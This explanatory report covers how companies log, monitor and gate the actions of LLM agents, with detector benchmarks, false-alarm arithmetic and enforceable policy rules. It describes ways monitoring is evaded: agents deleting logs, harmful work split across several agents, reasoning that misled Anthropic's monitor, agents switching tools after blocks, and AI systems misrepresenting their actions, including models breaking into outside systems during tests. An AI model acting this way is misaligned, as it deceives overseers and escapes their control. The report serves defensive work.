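Anyone who can edit a log can remove the evidence of what they did. The six agencies therefore advise running agents in environments from which they cannot write to logs. An agent could easily delete logs without intending to hide anything. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a user asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the principle, which predates agents, to two entries in NIST's general catalogue of security controls, one on dividing duties between people and one on protecting audit information from change and deletion.

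Coding agents on laptops fit this rule badly because the session history is a file on the employee's machine and the agent usually runs with the employee's permissions. Only the copy already sent to the central systems is out of the agent's reach, which is another reason to collect the history more often than once an hour.

A hash chain is a common way to protect a log from tampering. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Whoever controls the log could recompute the whole chain, so an outside party should hold a copy of a recent hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log of this kind for agents, with encrypted contents and hashes published on a blockchain. Its design goals explicitly exclude completeness, and the chain cannot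 reveal that an event never reached the recorder.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness alone wrote the record in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept a log that the running software wrote about itself. The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. It left out a reply by the model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The chain verified every time, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

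Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it rejected some of the model's replies without saving the replies or the rejections, yet the records looked complete. Of 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, though they looked like the others. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

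The researchers detected alterations to the harness's record by comparing it with a separate ledger, kept by their test environment, of what passed between harness and model. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record had been invented. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Twenty people who read altered and unaltered records without a ledger recognised 37% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones.

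Zhao gives a short proof that careful logging cannot replace the second record. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the agent's log contains only approved emails. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent an unapproved email and left it out, so someone who has only the log cannot confirm the claim. A valid signature doesn't help, because the log would carry one in either case. One delivered email with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals is enough to refute the claim.

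The proof assumes that other teams run the mail gateway and the approval system and that both keep accurate records. Many companies already have such systems for email, databases and logins, so the extra work is mostly comparing their logs with the agent's. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each class of consequential action, which is much less work than duplicating every record.

### What an agent's stated reasoning is worth

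Many agents write out their reasoning between tool calls, and the Uber sensor collects it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log this reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of material it retrieved. Reading the reasoning is often the quickest way to understand a long session. In the Jira example, a line such as "the ticket mentions a server, so I will look for a key to log in" would suggest that the agent overreached on its own.

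The reasoning is also text that the model generated, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the action. The six agencies note that some AI systems have given false information or misrepresented their actions. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, told Help Net Security that an agent's own account is "useful context, but it's not evidence". The distinction is sound, though his company sells an alternative to relying on such accounts.

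Readers of an agent's records tend to lose sight of which parts are only the agent's own words. In a study by Dai and colleagues, three language models read records of agents' runs, explained what had gone wrong, and quoted the passages they relied on. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output recorded by the harness. Even by this lenient standard, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' quotations were corroborated, while the models put the shares at about 87%, 96% and 94%. An agent that investigates other agents' sessions for a SOC may therefore mistake a confident explanation for a finding.

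If an agent writes in its reasoning that it is going beyond the request, that is a good reason to look closer, but if it gives an innocent explanation, the analyst should check that against another record, for example by seeing whether the ticket mentions a server at all. The agencies suggest automating part of this with software that flags discrepancies between what an agent said it would do and what it did. That comparison requires separate records of the agent's reasoning and actions, which is a practical reason to collect both.

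### A common format

Each agent product has its own names for the same things, so a SOC that monitors seven products has to translate seven sets of names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies already use for ordinary software, is defining common names for model calls, agent steps and tool calls. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and the database company Greptime (2026) found in May that the project had announced no date for a stable version. In June the project moved these conventions to their own repository. That repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

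Detection rules can stop working when field names change. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system", which identified the model's provider, with "gen_ai.provider.name". A rule that looks for the old name finds nothing in records that use the new one and raises no error, so the SOC may wrongly conclude that there was nothing to detect. OpenTelemetry says software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old format unless the user opts in to the new one, so two products can both follow OpenTelemetry and send different formats. A SOC can limit the damage by converting all records to one internal format on arrival and raising an alert when an expected field stops appearing.

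A stable vocabulary would still not settle what to record. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by researchers at the bank Barclays writing in their own name, extends OpenTelemetry with three groups of events: reasoning, such as setting a goal or reading from memory; actions, such as calling a tool; and coordination, such as starting another agent or referring a case to a person. Some frameworks expose all three groups, while others expose mainly actions, so how much a company can collect depends on the product. ISO is also developing a standard for AI system logging, which Zhao reports had reached its final-draft stage in late August.

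### Cost and privacy

Agents produce long, repetitive logs, largely because a model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time. Suppose a task has 28 steps and each adds 2,000 words. The conversation is 56,000 words long if stored once. Saving the full input of every call stores the first 2,000 words 28 times, the next 2,000 words 27 times and so on, which totals 812,000 words, more than 14 times as much. Saving each piece once avoids most of this repetition, and the six agencies recommend storage-efficient methods of this sort. Storage still grows with the number of sessions. At 10,000 sessions a day, Uber's 13 months of records would cover about four million sessions, and at the 200,000 a day in its more recent figures, about 80 million.

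These records contain a lot of information that employees and customers would consider private. A request to an agent may include a draft of a complaint or a colleague's salary, and tool call results include whatever files the agent opened. Uber removes the passwords and similar secrets that its scanning software finds, encrypts the data in transit, and lets only security staff read it. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before it went live. These measures protect employees from curious colleagues more than from their employer, which still keeps 13 months of their conversations with a tool that many of them use all day.

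Two design choices reduce what the employer has to hold. A second writer can store much less than the first. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway keeps a hash of each attachment, which is enough to check that the agent sent the approved document but doesn't reveal its contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every event and lets an investigator open one event without exposing the rest. Neither choice helps a detector that has to read the request to judge the action, so a company that wants to know why an agent acted has to accept some intrusion. It should limit that intrusion by deciding early who may read the records and when to delete them.

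### Does the infrastructure exist?

Srikumar and Nguyen argued in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (July 2026) that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that does not yet exist in mature form. They imagine a bank whose agents take on new clients by checking identities, credit histories and compliance risks. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to store and process. The bank would also lack some of the data, because it is spread across companies that do not share it. The risk is growing as more of the tools agents use act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money. The share of such tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

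One proposal is for companies to monitor according to risk, with detailed records for an agent that checks loan applications and light ones for an agent that summarises meetings. The proposal also includes a shared format with built-in privacy rules. Its precedent is network security, where teams learned to record a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for harm that shows up in large volumes, but it is poorly suited to tool calls. If one call in 1,000 were recorded, only about 3% of tasks averaging 28.5 calls would leave any record, and a single call that leaked a key would go unrecorded 999 times out of 1,000. For agents, it makes more sense to record every tool call briefly and keep full details only for risky deployments.

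Srikumar and Nguyen argue against restricting agents instead of monitoring them, because limits cover only failures somebody predicted. But limits also determine how much monitoring a company needs, since an agent that cannot reach client data does not need the bank's most expensive logging.

Uber's sensor is evidence against the broadest version of their claim. It had reached more than 7,200 machines when Li and colleagues wrote their paper, and Uber has since published its code. But Uber has a large engineering staff, and the sensor relies on reading session histories on machines the company owns. The bank in the example may buy its identity checks from a supplier whose agent runs on the supplier's servers. A sensor on the bank's laptops cannot find that agent's logs, so the bank will see only what the supplier has agreed to share.

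## Telling harmful sessions from normal work

Once a SOC has records of its agents' sessions, it has to work out which ones an analyst should read. It can write fixed rules that match particular actions, learn how an agent usually behaves and look for departures, or have a language model read and judge the sessions.

In the Jira example, an agent was asked to summarise a ticket but read the laptop's login keys and contacted an outside address. Each method could raise an alert: a fixed rule would match the opening of the key file, a baseline would show that this agent had never opened the file before, and a model would compare the action with the request and flag it because a summary doesn't need a key. If the task had required the key, the rule and the baseline would still raise alerts, and only the model's comparison could show that the access was justified.

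### Fixed rules

A fixed rule takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and lets an analyst see why it fired. It works best when the harm has a recognisable form. For example, login keys follow known patterns, and Uber uses pattern matching to find them in prompts. According to Li and colleagues, such checks fail when the verdict depends on what a tool actually does, on earlier steps in the session or on company policy.

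Analysts wrote many of the rules now in use to catch human attackers, before coding agents existed. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers how agents triggered such rules over seven days in June 2026 on Windows computers running the company's security software. Counted by machine, 56% of the blocks that agents triggered were for accessing credentials and 29% were for running code. The rule behind the largest share of the credential blocks detects programs that decrypt data saved in a web browser. A popular add-on for coding agents does this so that the agent can work in the user's browser. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should block it.

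In another case, an agent tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows tool that attackers also favour. When a rule blocked the download, the agent switched to a different tool, which another rule blocked. Switching tools after a block used to distinguish a person at the keyboard from a simple malicious script, but agents now do it routinely because they are built to keep trying.

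Sophos recommends adjusting some rules and leaving others alone. It has already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that looks for a way of formatting commands that attackers used as a mild disguise. The formatting was only ever a clue to who had written the command, and it is a much weaker clue now because agents happen to format commands similarly. The rule that detects decryption of browser passwords should stay, even if most of its alerts turn out to be harmless, because decryption exposes the passwords whoever does it.

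In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies. Her employer, Intezer, sells automated alert handling. About 73,000 of the alerts (0.43%) came from the use of AI tools. Of these, 94.1% were harmless, 5.8% showed risky behaviour without an attacker, such as agents running with their approval prompts switched off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. The confirmed attacks used AI companies' names as bait in fraudulent emails, and none came from an organisation's own agent.

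The installer for Claude's desktop program set off ransomware warnings at several of these companies. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts rated critical, because a coding agent was setting up its working environment. Intezer's software closed 82% of the AI-related alerts without showing them to anyone and sent 5.4% to an analyst. The monthly number of AI-related alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026, so a company that ignores the problem because it affects one alert in 230 may not be able to for long.

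There were about 16 harmless alerts for each risky case, which makes the risky cases easy to overlook. The figures also cover only behaviour that triggered a rule. Fishbein notes that employees who paste company documents into AI services rarely trigger an alert on their laptops, although much of the data leaves this way.

### Departures from a baseline

Fixed rules usually check one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful pattern across several. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives an example in which a single transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that somebody is splitting a payment to avoid scrutiny. An agent's behaviour can also shift gradually, for example because the vendor has updated the model, while every action stays within its permissions.

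To detect a shift, a monitor can compare how often the agent does each kind of thing now with how often it used to. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where q is the usual share of each kind of tool call, p is its recent share, and the sum runs over all kinds. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose 70% of an agent's calls normally read files, 20% run commands and 10% contact the web, and that this week the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. D is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.16. Whether that deserves an alert depends on how much D varies in ordinary weeks, so the team has to measure that first.

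The calculation takes little compute and needs no description of an attack. It suits harm that changes the amount of activity, such as an agent stuck in a loop or one that starts sending much more data than before. It is nearly useless for detecting a single harmful action. If the agent makes 1,000 calls in the usual proportions and then one extra web request that leaks a key, D is about 0.000005.

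Comparing sessions against a baseline also flags new behaviour, which is often harmless. A programmer who starts a new project changes the agent's mix of calls as much as an intruder might. Monitoring more kinds of behaviour produces more false alerts, because each one is another chance for something to look unusual by accident. Marín and Chaudhary correct for this by raising the alert threshold for each measure as they add more. They support their design with mathematical arguments and worked examples but have not yet measured its performance.

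Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product that first uses statistical models to find sessions that deviate from a baseline. A reasoning step then judges those sessions, and a last layer examines individual tool calls. All of this happens after the agents act, so it does not slow them down. Filtering first saves money, but a harmful session with ordinary-looking statistics may never reach the reasoning step that could recognise it. The overview contains no catch rate or false alarm rate.

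### Uber's two-stage detector

A language model can be used to judge whether the agent's actions fit what the user wanted, as an analyst would. But it takes seconds rather than microseconds, and checking each session costs money. Its verdicts can also change when the vendor updates it, so Li and colleagues fix the version of each model they use and rerun their tests before changing it.

They also divide the work between two models. The first, GPT-4o, reads every session that Uber's sensor collects and looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that involve credentials or permissions, and risky combinations of steps that are harmless on their own. It is instructed to clear only plainly harmless sessions and pass on any doubtful ones.

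Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the sessions that GPT-4o passes on, and can consult any or all of three sources. A tool's source code shows what the tool actually does, which may differ from its description. A threat intelligence library lists known attack techniques with advice on recognising them. Analysts write some of its entries, and software that tries out attacks in a closed test environment produces others. The company's policies show whether an action breaks a rule even if it does no obvious harm. The model might use all three sources for a file write, but only the policies for a simple read.

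Li and colleagues tried this on a staged version of the Jira attack. The detector flagged the instructions hidden in a ticket, the agent's access to credentials and the transfer of data off the laptop, and identified them as parts of one attack.

### What the benchmark measured

For a broader test, Li and colleagues ran the detector on their benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 harmful and 260 harmless. The harmful tasks covered 17 attack techniques, and the agents had 729 tools to choose from. They also ran three other detectors on the same tasks. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a small model with fixed rules. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check behaviour against 47 security policies. ALRPHFS compares behaviour with 301 learned attack patterns and passes ambiguous cases to Claude Sonnet 4.

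| Detector | Harmful tasks caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Cost per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

Uber's detector caught the most attacks and was the only one without false alarms. The delay hardly matters while the sensor delivers its records once an hour. The price matters more. At $0.024 per session, 10,000 sessions cost $240 a day, and 200,000 cost $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year.

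Uber's detector probably benefited from being tested on a benchmark designed by the same team. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection with 38 harmful and 55 harmless tasks, it caught all 38 attacks but raised three false alarms, a rate of 5.5%. ALRPHFS caught 32 attacks and also raised three false alarms, while LlamaFirewall caught 37 but raised 21. Uber's detector still did best, but by a much smaller margin than on Uber's own benchmark. LlamaFirewall caught the second most attacks on AgentDojo, after catching the fewest on Uber's benchmark.

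Uber's detector missed 14 attacks in its own benchmark, including four of the five in which the agent abused permissions it had. These attacks are hard to detect because each action is one the agent could legitimately take. The detector caught all five attempts to get around security controls.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When every session skipped the first stage and went straight to the investigating model, the catch rate rose from 67% to about 80%. More than a third of the missed attacks therefore seem to have been sessions that GPT-4o cleared as plainly harmless in the first stage, despite its instructions to pass on anything doubtful. Skipping that stage also led to two false alarms, raised the cost by 29% to $0.031 a task, and increased the average delay from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. The first stage saved less money than one might expect,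 because it settled only 41% of the tasks alone, and each of those still cost $0.017, compared with $0.029 for a full investigation.

Removing the tools' source code hurt detection most: the catch rate fell to 57%, and the published scores imply about five false alarms. Without threat intelligence, the catch rate was 59%, with about two false alarms. Removing the company policies changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's attacks, most of which were wrong by any standard. The policies would probably be more useful to a company mainly worried about staff and agents breaking its internal rules.

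GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. Newer models would probably catch more, but they would not necessarily raise fewer false alarms on real work, as Uber's experience in production illustrates.

### What analysts found in production

Analysts at Uber review and label each session the detector flags. They judged 34% of these alerts to be real problems, mostly exposed credentials. Another 17% were real but not malicious, mainly the company's own security staff testing its defences. The remaining 49% were false, although the detector had been right every time in the benchmark.

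As with the agents that sort a SOC's alerts, the rarity of harm explains much of the gap. In the benchmark, one task in seven was harmful, so a detector could raise some false alarms and still look good. The version without a first stage caught about 80% of the attacks and raised two false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, so 94% of its alerts were right. If the same version ran on 10,000 real sessions, ten of them harmful, it would catch eight and wrongly flag about 77 at the same error rates. Fewer than one alert in ten would be right.

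Harmless sessions were also harder to recognize in production. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to write new harmless tasks as variations on existing ones, whereas the production false alarms came largely from long sessions where an agent worked through many files in a large codebase. These sessions contain a lot that could look suspicious, such as passwords in test files and code that deletes things.

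The kinds of harm differed too. The benchmark spreads its attacks over 17 techniques, while leaked secrets were the most common problem in practice. In their 2026 slides, Li and colleagues describe prompt injection as surprisingly rare at Uber, so the perfect catch rate on AgentDojo is for an attack that Uber's analysts seldom see. Attacks through tampered software packages and add-ons, however, were becoming more frequent.

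Li and colleagues add that many of the "false" alerts were deliberate escalations of complicated sessions, which analysts then found to be harmless, and should not count as errors in the same way. That is a fair defence of the detector, but analysts still spent time on those alerts. The 17% involving security testers would be easier to remove, because a detector that could identify the testers could skip their sessions, but it would then ignore the accounts an intruder would most want.

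### The rule of three

Zero false alarms in 260 tasks does not mean that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance that a detector gets through n harmless tasks without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. A rate of 1% would produce a clean result in 260 tasks about 7% of the time, so a clean result cannot rule it out. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates that would have produced the result less than 5% of the time. The limit is then where

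(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so f is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 260 tasks the limit is 3/260, or 1.15%.

The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is, since it gives an upper limit and not an estimate.

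At 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, a false alarm rate of 1.15% would produce about 115 false alarms a day. At 200,000 sessions, it would produce about 2,300. The other three detectors had measured rates between 11.5% and 15.4%, which would produce about 1,150 to 1,540 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions and 23,000 to 31,000 at 200,000.

Uber's production figures suggest that its real false alarm rate is well below the 1.15% limit. If the detector catches two-thirds of the sessions it should flag, as in the benchmark, and these make up the 51% of alerts that were not false, the false alarm rate is about 0.64 times the share of sessions that deserve a flag. For that rate to reach 1.15%, about 1.8% of all sessions would have to deserve a flag, or 180 a day out of 10,000. Li and colleagues report hundreds of serious credential exposures over more than ten months, which suggests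 that far fewer sessions do.

A company can measure its own false-alarm rate more directly. To show with the same confidence that a detector raises at most one false alarm per 10,000 harmless sessions, it needs 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. Uber had that many sessions in three days in October 2025, and someone only has to read the ones that set off an alert. Missed attacks are much harder to count because they are hidden among the sessions that nobody reads. A test with planted attacks is also limited by its sample size, since a detector that catches 38 out of 38 could still miss about 8% of attacks.

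### Counting calls or counting sessions

A false alarm rate can be measured per tool call or per session, and the two are very different. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls, and the flags are independent, a session of 28.5 calls has a 77% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^28.5).

In practice, flags tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, on agents that might leak data. At a nominal rate of 5% per call, the probe flagged at least one call in 59% of test sessions, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. Of the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. That may be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer. If each flag stops the agent, more than half of the sessions would halt, so a detector that stops agents needs a threshold set per session.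 If flags were independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of sessions with 28.5 calls would require a rate of about 0.035% per call.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic faced a far lower base rate of harmful sessions in 2026, after several of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. To look for other cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work.

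Like Uber's detector, the search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9% of the total) that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Those four incidents consisted of seven runs, about one in every 69 million transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the transcripts it read, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

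The first stage could be so simple because breaking into systems over the internet required the model to reach the internet. Uber's first stage has no similar sign to check for, because a session that deletes files it shouldn't looks much like one that deletes files it should.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence about the catch rate. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four were also ones that earlier searches had found. The first of those searches covered 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident because it left out a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

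Anthropic also checked whether its newer after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. They would have missed the most worrying one because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Detectors, like analysts, therefore need to treat an agent's account of its actions with caution, and Anthropic says it is working to make its monitors harder to mislead.

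### Agents that each look harmless

The detectors above all judge one session at a time. An attacker can divide a harmful job among several agents under separate accounts, so no single session contains enough to justify an alert. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied this from the point of view of a company that provides agents to many customers. At modest false alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one session but only about 20% of those spread over several.

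One remedy is to combine weak evidence across sessions. An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The software then converts the text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and assigns the request to the nearest group of earlier requests. Each group keeps its most suspicious members. When their combined scores pass a threshold, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. Two requests with scores of 0.4 might each pass unnoticed, but ten about the same target would not. The software rarely calls the language model, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

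Brown and colleagues mixed these attacks with ordinary traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouped monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and wrongly refused something in 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouped monitor caught 66% with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, and the ordinary one caught 55%. Grouping also helped catch attacks earlier, which shortens the exposure window.

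The gain shrinks as traffic grows because harmless requests end up in the same groups as harmful ones. In a test with 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.5% means about 400 of them are wrongly flagged, more than the 272 harmful conversations in the test. Harmful conversations would make up an even smaller share of real traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might do better at the same traffic.

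A company that monitors its own agents has an advantage because it doesn't have to guess from the wording which sessions belong together. Suppose one agent exports a customer list to a shared folder, a second compresses the file, and a third emails it to an outside address. The wording of the three requests may have nothing in common, but the company's records can show that all three agents handled the same file, particularly if it labels files with the conversation they came from. A detector that groups sessions by shared files, accounts or tickets could then present the export and the email to an analyst as one case.

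## Stopping an action before or after it takes effect

A detector that reads records after an action can shorten the exposure window but cannot close it. Closing it requires a check between the agent's choice of an action and the action itself. The tool call is the obvious place for that check, because an agent cannot affect anything outside itself until the harness carries out a call.

### The inline check

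An inline check makes the harness wait for a decision before it runs an action. If the model replies with a command to delete a folder, for example, the harness first sends the command to a decision point, along with any context the decision needs, such as the user's request and the agent's identity. The decision point may be a list of rules, a classifier or a service on another machine, and it returns one of four answers. "Allow" lets the command run as written. "Change" replaces it with a safer one, such as one that moves the folder to an archive. "Hold" suspends it until a person approves or refuses it. "Deny" cancels it, and the harness reports the refusal so that the model can revise its plan.

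In late 2025, Cursor and Claude Code introduced hooks, a general mechanism for stopping an agent's actions. As Li and colleagues explain, a hook starts a separate program at a fixed stage of the agent's loop, such as before a prompt goes to the model, and passes it the data in a structured message. The program can record, alter or block the data, so a security team can add its own check without rewriting the agent.

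An inline check delays the agent at every call. Uber's detector takes 18.5 seconds on average to evaluate a task, and if a harness waited that long at each of 28.5 calls, it would delay the agent by nearly nine minutes. Inline checks therefore tend to be much simpler than the monitors that read records later.

Several rules may match the same call and disagree. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) settle this with a fixed order in which deny overrides review by a person and review overrides allow, whichever rule the software reads first. A call that matches no rule goes to a person. A rule can also require evidence, such as a current approval and a plan for reversing the change, and if a document is missing, "allow" becomes "review". In 60,000 synthetic cases, the system never allowed an action it should have stopped. On 150 cases drawn from EU and Austrian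 regulations, however, it was more cautious than the two people who labelled them, and such caution takes up reviewers' time. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the labellers' judgement.

Like a gateway's record, a check covers only the calls that pass through it. As *guardscope* (2026) points out, actions can take effect by other routes from the same machine, so a company that relies on one checkpoint needs the operating system to close those routes.

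### When the check itself fails

Sometimes the decision point crashes, loses its connection or takes too long while the harness has a call waiting. The check "fails open" if the harness then lets the call through, and "fails closed" if the harness blocks it.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, averaging 28.5 calls each, and the check times out once in 1,000 calls. If the check fails closed, about 280 sessions a day have a call blocked for reasons unrelated to safety. If it fails open, about 285 calls a day go unchecked. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful call would go unchecked about once every 35 days.

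The case for failing open on those numbers depends on time-outs being scattered at random, but real time-outs cluster. During an hour's outage, every agent in the company would run unchecked, and an attacker who could cause the outage would time the harmful call for that hour.

A better policy is to set a separate rule for each kind of action, along the lines of the four permissions. While the check is down, an agent can go on reading public documentation, but it should not delete a database. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system similarly rejects malformed requests and sends unfamiliar actions to a person, rather than permitting or forbidding everything it cannot classify.

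"Hold" can also fail when nobody answers the agent's request for approval. If silence counts as refusal, a SOC agent that asks at 3 a.m. to disable a stolen administrator account must wait while the intruder keeps working. If silence counts as consent after 15 minutes, the agent acts without approval after a delay. Either setting may be right for a given action, depending on the act-or-wait rule, but someone should choose it deliberately rather than rely on a product's default.

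### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any inline check, however fast and reliable. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". (Even some of those are out of its reach.)

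A monitor can observe only the run so far. Halting the run is therefore justified only at a definite point where a rule is broken and no later step could fix the violation.

Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is "send no message after reading a file". The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program opens a file. From then on, it halts the program if the program tries to send anything. For an agent, the same two states can enforce "make no outside connection after opening customer data". The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened customer data, not interpret what the agent is trying to do.

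The rule "an agent that switches off the firewall must eventually switch it back on" never gives a monitor grounds to halt the agent. However long the firewall has been off, the agent might restore it in the next minute, so the rule is never definitely broken.

Schneider discusses a similar rule, that no user should wait forever for a resource, and notes that a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property. If the firewall can be off for at most ten minutes, the breach occurs at a definite moment. Halting the agent then leaves the firewall off, so the deadline gives the SOC a dependable alarm, but something other than the agent has to restore the firewall. A team could also forbid the agent from doing anything else while the firewall is off. A monitor can enforce this stricter rule, but the rule also blocks harmless work, a drawback Schneider attributes to stricter substitutes in general.

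In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) examines which rules a check before each action can enforce on agents that call tools. The check can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient because it needs only a running total. With a limit of $10,000, an agent that splits a payment into transfers of $4,800 gets two through, and the check denies the third, which would bring the total to $14,400. The check cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it cannot reverse a payment already sent, and refusing the payment would also block agents that would have confirmed. Letting the check change actions as well as block them does not allow it to enforce any more rules.

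Ray's third kind of rule is "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list". It has the right form, but enforcing it requires a person or a program to recognise personal data. If a classifier does this, it will make mistakes, so the formal guarantee is only as reliable as the classifier.

Separate checks combine safely because each still enforces its own rule, but approved actions don't always combine safely. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that an agent can take a series of steps that are each rightly allowed but that nobody would have allowed as a whole. It also argues that a monitor of single runs cannot enforce rules about an action's purpose, such as "Read the key only in order to register it." A classifier can guess at purpose, as Uber's detector does, but a list of forbidden steps cannot express such a rule.

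### Rules written for agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers security teams a small language for writing rules they can enforce. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model re-examine its plan. The software evaluates rules before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes.

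The researchers tested it in three settings. In one, a set of 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories, they report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The higher figure leaves out 58 unflagged cases from two categories, where the programs turned out not to contain the flaw that the request had asked for. That leaves 333 of 364, or 91%. A person inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

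In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action but lowered the share of safe tasks the agent completed from 59% to 54%. In eight driving scenarios that had led to traffic violations, vehicles with the rules obeyed the law every time. For programs, evaluating a rule took about three milliseconds, while the average run took 25 seconds.

These results come from rules written by people who knew the hazards, which is the easy case. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the rules from descriptions and a few examples, its rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The model tended to write rules that were too narrow, listing only the sensitive files it had seen, or too broad. Told to prevent dangerous pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Newer models would probably write better rules, but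 a person would still have to check them for both faults.

AgentSpec's rules mostly check one action at a time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs to test a logical language for rules that cover several steps and can include times and quantities. Such rules can better distinguish unsafe behavior from safe behavior, but they depend on the content of the record, some of which may come from an attacker.

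### Acting on a prediction

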